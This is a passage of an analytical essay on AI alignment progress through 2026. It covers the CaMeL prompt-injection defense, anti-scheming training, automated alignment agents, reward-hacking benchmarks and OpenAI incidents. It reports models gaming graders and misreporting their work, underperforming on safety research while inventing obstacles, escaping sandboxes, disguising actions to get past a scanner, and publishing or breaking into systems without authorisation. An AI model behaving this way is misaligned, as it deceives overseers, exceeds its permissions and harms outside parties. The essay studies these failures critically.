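Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and newer models can still be hijacked. In 2026 VentureBeat reported a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent with the later Claude Opus 4.8, before additional safeguards were applied. This doesn't mean that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.5, because browser agents face different attacks. The published figures can't be used to rank companies either, because developers disclose results from different tests. Anthropic publishes results from Gray Swan's benchmark and from its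 own browser test, while OpenAI reports on an internal test of the services its models connect to.

### CaMeL

David C's argument is about what happens inside a language model, so ordinary software outside the model could still enforce the boundary. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced a system called CaMeL that does this.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the latest invoice from her plumber. In CaMeL, one language model sees her request but none of her emails. It writes a short program to find the plumber's latest invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. Ordinary software runs the program step by step. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the two numbers, but it can't use any tools.

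If the invoice also contains an order to forward the user's bank statements, the program won't follow it, because the program has no step for forwarding anything and the model that wrote it never received the order. This is true however the order is worded, so nobody has to train a filter to recognise such orders.

An attacker could still change the account number on the invoice, so that the planned payment goes to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before using a tool. The policy might allow payments to accounts the user has paid before and require her approval for any others. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, contrasts this with an ordinary sandbox, which may let a program send email but can't detect private information in a particular message.

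CaMeL therefore provides a guarantee about actions, as long as the software that runs the program is correct and the policy is right. It doesn't guarantee that what the assistant tells its user is true. If a web page contains a lie, the second model may include it in a summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also finds weaknesses in the programs, which are written in a restricted form of Python. Features such as Python's error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. The follow-up proposes a simpler language designed for security.

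This protection limits what the assistant can do. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an assistant with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% without it. That seems a small loss for a guarantee, especially since some of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke caused far larger losses. But users also have to write policies and answer requests for approval, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading.

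Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL, so they weren't neutral, but their reason is sound. If the assistant has settled its plan before it reads the attacker's text, the text can't change the plan. They add that such designs work only for a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do.

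However, many useful tasks don't allow the assistant to plan first. If a user says "read this customer's complaint and do whatever is needed to fix it", the assistant can't choose its actions until it has read the complaint. Similarly, an agent that browses the web often has to choose its next click based on the last page it read. A programmer, by contrast, can nearly always write a database command before knowing which name a visitor will type, so parameterised queries do little to limit what a program can do.

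CaMeL meets the standard of a closed class for part of prompt injection. For tasks that an assistant can plan in advance, its design stops incoming text from adding actions the user didn't ask for. A company could use CaMeL for payments and give a more flexible browsing agent no access to anything whose loss would do serious harm.

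## Experiments in training away bad behaviour

Even when no attacker is involved, a model may flatter its users, cheat on a task or hide a mistake because its training left it with that tendency. Developers usually respond with more training, which often lowers the failure rate in that model. They also need to know whether the failure returns after further training, and whether the same remedy works on the next model. A remedy that lasted through further training and worked on many models would be a general method, at least for that one failure.

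### Training a model not to scheme

A model schemes if it pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people it works for. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, described an attempt to train it away. They looked for covert actions, in which a model hides something that matters to the people it works for. For example, an agent might break a rule to finish a job and leave this out of its report. Training made covert actions rarer but didn't eliminate them.

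It is hard to know how much of the fall in covert actions was real, because a model took fewer of them when it reasoned about being evaluated. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the tasks it thinks are real and 2% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will measure a rate of 18.2%. If training then teaches it only to recognise nine tests in ten, the measured rate will fall to 3.8%, although the model behaves as before in real use.

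A more honest model and a model that is better at recognising tests can therefore get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about a task without changing the task, as Hsu and Arnesen later did in their experiment with warnings.

### AI agents that repair models

By August 2026 AI agents could do much of this repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten failures. These included sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees), deception, privacy violations and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task).

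For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They tried to repair a small open-weight model with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On each attempt, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before their next attempt. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on the tests.

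Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 80%, for example, had closed half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

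The agents improved all ten scores, but they had spent two days working towards those scores, so Chen and colleagues tested the methods in other ways. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The repaired models also did better in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

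These were reductions, and some were modest. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

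Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods and so was partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have scored above zero if the researchers could have run them once and corrected obvious faults. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

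Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents began by reading a survey of human research, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried to fix all ten failures at once, because fixing one can worsen another. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the alignment measure. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Anthropic's training had to cover much more than the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise its score on this measure.

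### A general method or faster repair

The agents used different training methods for different failures rather than one general method. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two answers. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the internal activity that drives refusals.

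The search for a method worked on every failure. Each new model may still need its own remedy, but if agents can reliably find one in two days, a developer can schedule that research much as it schedules upkeep. It is also cheap. At about $4 an hour, five agents cost $960 for the full 48 hours, less than the $1,200 a person could earn for one eight-hour idea. (Neither figure includes the chips used for training.)

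I would call this faster repair, with some chance of growing into a general method.

The search needs a score to improve, so somebody must first notice a failure and build good tests for it. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and testing for these would leave time for far fewer attempts than half-hour training runs allow.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the repair lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use a lot of such training, for example to make models better at programming, and it may reward the same shortcuts that the repair removed.

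The agents sometimes cheated, and monitoring caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might give it a higher score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

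Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that systematic errors could go unnoticed by both people and agents, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its model is aligned. This risk is greater when people have to judge the quality of the research themselves than when a benchmark measures whether a repair worked.

### Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, reward hacking briefly looked solved in one model. peralice ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of honeypots, environments that offer an agent an easy way to cheat. The cheating rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and only two produced many cases, which raised the average to about 10%. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time.

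peralice thought that Anthropic might really have solved straightforward reward hacking. The automated grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's own account of them was so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported its work. It claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. Anyone who relied on the model's account would have counted these cases as honest work.

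peralice also tried an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, and Fable 5.2 cheated on that too. Overall it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The improvement was therefore narrower than the honeypot results had suggested.

The other surprise came from a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat. When peralice added one line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

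The near-zero rates elsewhere may therefore be partly due to the model recognising those environments as tests. But the added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, and that kind of information changed agents' behaviour in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. Fable 5.2 may have treated the line as a hint that people cared how it got its result. Testing a line that mentioned a benchmark but not what it measured would help separate these explanations.

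peralice calls the work "very tentative". It took a couple of days, and the added line was the most telling of several changes from an earlier experiment. After a reader's comment, peralice also dropped the original title, which had called the model paranoid.

### Reward hacking across developers

Reward hacking has long been a familiar problem. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, described models from several developers exploiting bugs in scoring code. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them. The models evidently understood what users wanted, so explaining the task better wasn't enough to stop the exploits.

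By December 2026, some developers' models had much lower rates of reward hacking than others. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards that includes a test of reward hacking in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that both did worse than the open-weight models near the bottom of the list.

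Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. Its results are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce this failure, at least in the scenarios tested, and that a fix at one company doesn't automatically spread to the others. They don't show how much of the difference between models comes from training, since the models also vary in size and purpose (Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, isn't Google's flagship).

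A low average can also hide a serious weakness. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the rest scores 4%. Results also depend on which scenarios are used. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 in peralice's test.

A model that resists one kind of failure may still be prone to another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result in Gray Swan's prompt injection test, where attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time.

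### From one Astra model to the next

OpenAI's models from July to November 2026 show more directly what carries over. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and was better at resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection.

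GPT-6 Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of a task. In simulations by AISI, it completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra often identified the task's limits in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. When researchers told it that anything not listed was out of bounds, the behaviour became much less common.

GPT-6 Astra also did worse work when a task looked like safety research, a failure OpenAI had not seen in GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's comparison of matched programming tasks. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16% when framed as work on AI abilities. It abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist, and OpenAI's monitors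 didn't flag this as misalignment.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. If so, training that discourages open refusals could have replaced them with a failure that is harder to see. Whatever the cause, a list of the previous model's failures would not have included this one.

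OpenAI never released its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. It had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to trade off persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, because an agent that keeps trying after its first approach fails will finish more jobs but also run into more restrictions and have more reason to look for ways around them.

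OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In the passages thezvi quotes, the company says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. This is some evidence that OpenAI's training methods carried over to a more capable model.

Other results got worse. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. For example, an agent might fail to open three of the 40 files it had to check, then report the results for the other 37 without mentioning the missing three. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says that OpenAI is still investigating the causes. Problems with honest communication were one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New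 Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so the company hadn't fully repaired a weakness it already knew about.

OpenAI reran its tests early on and found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had also fallen. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses, but thezvi says this only partly fixed the problem. GPT-6 Astra had resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, but that improvement didn't automatically carry over to this model.

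### Solvable but not solved

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks alignment is unsolved but looks increasingly solvable. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, his main reason is that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. They don't need a complete solution before they start, and each model gives them something to study.

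Other researchers have given further reasons for optimism. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of FAR.AI, points out that models learn a lot about human values from the text they train on, so developers don't have to teach those values from scratch. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers "model organisms" useful. These are models in which researchers deliberately produce a failure to study it and test remedies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says basic methods for using AI to supervise stronger AI have worked better than he expected.

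Leike qualifies his case by saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. With effort, people can usually still check a model's work and so tell whether a remedy has succeeded, though this is becoming less true in some fields, including mathematics. Hubinger and Greenblatt also expect the harder problem to come with models much more capable than people. Leike adds that a solvable problem stays unsolved unless people keep working on it.

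thezvi draws a less hopeful conclusion from OpenAI's similar scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he thinks a developer whose scores stay level is losing ground.

The invented model from the anti-scheming example shows how this could happen. It acted covertly in 20% of the tasks it classified as real and 2% of those it classified as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, its overall rate of covert action in testing is 11%. Suppose its successor recognises three quarters of tests and still acts covertly in 2% of those. If its overall rate is also 11%, it must be acting covertly in 38% of the tasks it classifies as real.

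Growing ability can increase risk even if the tests are accurate. An agent that does ten times as much work with the same failure rate per task will fail ten times as often, and it may have access to more valuable systems. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes OpenAI's Pachocki as saying "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

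thezvi's argument gives a good reason not to treat level scores as proof of level safety, but it doesn't show that safety has fallen. For models that behave worse in tests than in real use, like the six in OpenAI's November study, better recognition of tests could make the scores too pessimistic. Developers need to know how much recognition changes behaviour, and in which direction.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, investigators linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema found little or nothing in Anthropic's account about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

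## What deployed systems have taught their developers

Real use eventually shows how a model behaves outside tests, and iterative deployment is the policy of learning from that behavior. OpenAI has built its approach to safety around this policy and has published detailed accounts of several failures, so much of the evidence about whether the policy works comes from one company.

### GPT-4o's flattery

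On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon noticed that it praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports of flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

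OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No test before release measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company's written rules for its models already discouraged it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

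The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it tested whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model tends to please them. The training had the same weakness, since the update added a reward for the kind of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

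By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its pre-release review and decided that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to explain the known limitations of minor updates.

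In about three days, public use exposed a fault that earlier checks had missed or underrated. OpenAI could have found it before release, because it knew about the risk and could have built a test for it. But one of the biggest lessons OpenAI named was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that would have been harder to learn from its own staff.

### The long-horizon model

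A year later, OpenAI learned from failures that far fewer people were exposed to. It had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff began using the model under monitoring.

Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside sites, and then published the results. On another task, it tried to obtain other entrants' private solutions. When a scanner blocked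 it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user that it was getting round the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught these failures, partly because the company had designed many of its controls to judge one action at a time. A guard who inspects a visitor's bag each morning might, over a week, let in all the parts of a tool he would have confiscated whole. Similarly, a model that works for days can take many individually acceptable steps towards a result its user would never have approved.

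OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It had also noticed that its models got worse at retaining their instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It then built a monitor that reads the whole record of a session and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model did.

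OpenAI checked the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention by 20 July, several weeks later.

This is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. Staff encountered the failures before any customer had the model, and those failures led to specific changes. OpenAI also says that better results on the new tests were accompanied by safer behaviour in real use. That is the most important claim in its account, because a developer can easily train a model to pass a test without improving anything else.

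This result comes only from OpenAI, though, and the company published no counts, so an outsider can't tell whether the monitor catches 60% of the misbehaviour or 99%. OpenAI also decided what counted as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to shut down, and did no damage only because the command timed out. Someone grading that case by the damage it could have done might not have rated it low severity.

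The episode is evidence for a repeatable process of repair, but much weaker evidence for a general method of making models safe. OpenAI's old controls were no longer adequate for a new kind of model, so it had to invent a new kind of monitor, which took research rather than routine maintenance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The day after it published this account, OpenAI disclosed a much worse failure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, had announced the week before that it had detected and contained an AI agent in its systems. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI investigated and found that its own models were responsible, namely GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

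OpenAI was testing AI models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work, because refusals make that ability hard to measure. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and sought data that could raise their scores. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that hundreds of agents coordinated, and that Sam Altman called the incident the company's "most severe" to date.

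Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to news reports that the models had "gone rogue". She thinks this language mistakes a faulty reward on an assigned task for autonomy, and that few people understand how limited sandboxes are. She is right that somebody had set the models a hacking task and rewarded them for a high score. But the testers hadn't asked for an attack on another company, and when an agent does its assigned job by breaking into someone else's computers, both alignment and containment have failed. Her objection matters in practice because better-built sandboxes might prevent many such incidents, whatever the models are inclined to do.

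The break-in raises a harder question for iterative deployment because OpenAI had already seen a persistent model search for ways out of its sandbox and had built a monitor that read whole sessions. It apparently wasn't using that kind of monitor on the hacking test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company later expanded its monitoring from high-risk internal use and the main training runs to a wider range of work with tools.

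OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with the expanded monitoring switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, since the people who built it knew about this attack. Still, with that much warning, OpenAI might well have prevented the break-in using a safeguard similar to one it already used elsewhere. As with MD5, people knew of a better method before they had adopted it everywhere.

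The break-in also happened during a test, which developers usually think of as the safe stage before a risky release. Releasing a model gradually does not protect outsiders if the test itself can affect them.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It assessed each kind of work before letting that work restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The extra monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

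OpenAI expected staff to pause work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false. In September a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

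OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

OpenAI responded to the failed stop with a system called Control Room. Before a model can produce output for a research job, the software that runs the model has to get permission from Control Room. When a person or an automated monitor stops the job, Control Room refuses further permission, and all output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, work on the most capable models also stops until someone repairs it.

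This protection nearly eliminates one class of failure, in which runs continue after someone has decided to stop them, because stopping a job doesn't depend on how the job responds. It fails if a model runs outside the system, so OpenAI keeps checking for that. It also does nothing until someone or something decides to stop the job, and in September people had hesitated over that decision.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that sometimes acted without permission and misreported its work. This went better than any of the earlier episodes because OpenAI found the faults before the planned public release. Testing before release, rather than learning from customers, deserves part of the credit, though OpenAI may have learned what to test for from its earlier failures.

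### The November safeguards

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI no longer thought it could rely on sandboxes to contain its most capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes four kinds of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block particular actions or outputs, and monitoring. The company changes the balance between them as a model moves from research to use by its staff and then by the public.

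During research, OpenAI mainly tries to contain the model. Its training environments no longer have live internet access, and several barriers surround them, including virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one) and limits on network traffic. According to a Chinese news report on the post, by IT Home, the risk rises when staff start using a model, because they may give it access to the internet, their Slack messages and the company's code. An isolated model can't do much useful office work, so at this stage OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, particularly for attempts to leak data or get round security. After public release, OpenAI also has to deal with customers who try to misuse the model.

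The arrangement applies the lesson of July sensibly, but its layers may be less independent than they look. A model skilled enough at hacking to escape a sandbox is also more likely to escape the virtual machine around it. Monitoring helps more because it doesn't depend on containment working, but it relies partly on reading models' reasoning, which Pachocki says is becoming less informative. Alignment would help most, since the other layers don't have to stop a model that isn't trying to escape, but developers understand alignment less than the other layers.

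### Who bore the harm

OpenAI learned something from each of these failures, but much of any harm fell on other people. In April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and most users can't have known they were trying out a new personality. OpenAI restored the old model within days, but that was too late for anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine with the new one's encouragement. The company gave no estimate of how many people were harmed, if any.

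The long-horizon model's unauthorised post affected a small public competition to train a language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but other competitors had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This did no obvious damage and may have helped the field. But OpenAI couldn't take the information back, and the same would have been true if the model had published a customer's medical records.

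Hugging Face, which bore the harm in July, had not agreed to take part in any experiment and had to find and contain the intruder itself. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays reporting by Axios, says that the models accessed limited private data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk.

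OpenAI bore the cost of the pauses and of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that pays for delays but for only some of the harm its failures cause has a reason to accept more risk than the people around it would choose. Publicity and lawsuits shift some of the cost of that harm back to the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

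### Robinson's argument

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI should give up the approach it calls iterative deployment.

He starts from the claim, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), that trial and error by nature "guarantees periodic failures". This is hard to dispute, because a developer that learns from failures needs some failures to learn from. But it doesn't yet count against the approach. A developer that planned more carefully would have failures too, since no amount of testing before release can show that a complex system will almost never fail. The two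 approaches should be compared by how many failures each produces and where they happen, because a company can learn as much from a failure in front of ten employees as from one in front of millions of customers.

Robinson's next premise is that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". OpenAI's account of the long-horizon model supports this. Earlier models gave up when they met the same kind of restriction, while the new one searched for an hour and found a way past it. The weakness in the sandbox presumably existed all along, and became dangerous when a model was persistent and skilled enough to use it.

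The public record is less clear about whether harm has grown. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 could reach hundreds of millions of people, some of whom may have been mentally ill, while the attack on Hugging Face exposed limited private data at one company. The flattery arguably did more damage. OpenAI also discloses more than it used to, so a rise in reported incidents doesn't prove that incidents are becoming more common. However, the range of things a system can do that nobody asked for has clearly grown.

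Robinson concludes from these premises that "the time for trial and error is over", as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports. The conclusion also requires that failures become intolerable before developers learn to limit them. Safeguards improve too, and if they improve faster than the hazard grows, the harm falls each year. Robinson partly supports the missing premise by warning of an irreversible loss of control, which he thinks would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A good average record isn't reassuring if one possible failure is that bad.

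He asks that AI companies bring in safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also asks that, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers develop new science to ensure that models will make safe choices "when we aren't looking" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). thezvi also quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, because nobody yet knows how to do it.

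In effect, Robinson wants something like a general method before AI becomes much more powerful. The experiments needed to find one will surely include failures, so he can't be against all trial and error. His argument is strongest against trials that can hurt people outside the laboratory and against building the next system before anyone understands why the last one failed.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and its improved monitoring. The pauses were real and expensive, and Robinson's critics can fairly cite them as evidence that the company responds to what it learns. But both of the big training pauses came after a model had got out, and Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI waits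 until something has gone wrong before it stops. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better answer to him.

Some of his former colleagues agreed with much of the criticism. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called its core correct, and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws, which "doesn't actually speed up learning but just speeds up shipping".

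Brundage's distinction helps in judging the earlier cases. OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update after its testers had expressed unease. It could have investigated their concerns first, so releasing the update saved time as well as providing knowledge. The limited use of the long-horizon model is much easier to defend, because the failures were new and only a few employees had access.

An OpenAI employee who writes as roon disagreed with the regret Brundage originally expressed, and called iterative deployment a massive success. He argued that if systems have now become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. He may be right, but the policy could have worked until now and still need to end, as Robinson believes.

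OpenAI has moved some way towards Robinson's position, starting before he published it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most capable models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Under such a rule, a developer would have to produce its evidence before building the next system instead of repairing that system afterwards. However, much of the available evidence comes from tests with the weaknesses already described.

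### Faults and symptoms

In response to OpenAI's account of the long-horizon model, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that iterative deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. He wrote that "you are sitting on a time bomb" if you instead patch each symptom as it appears.

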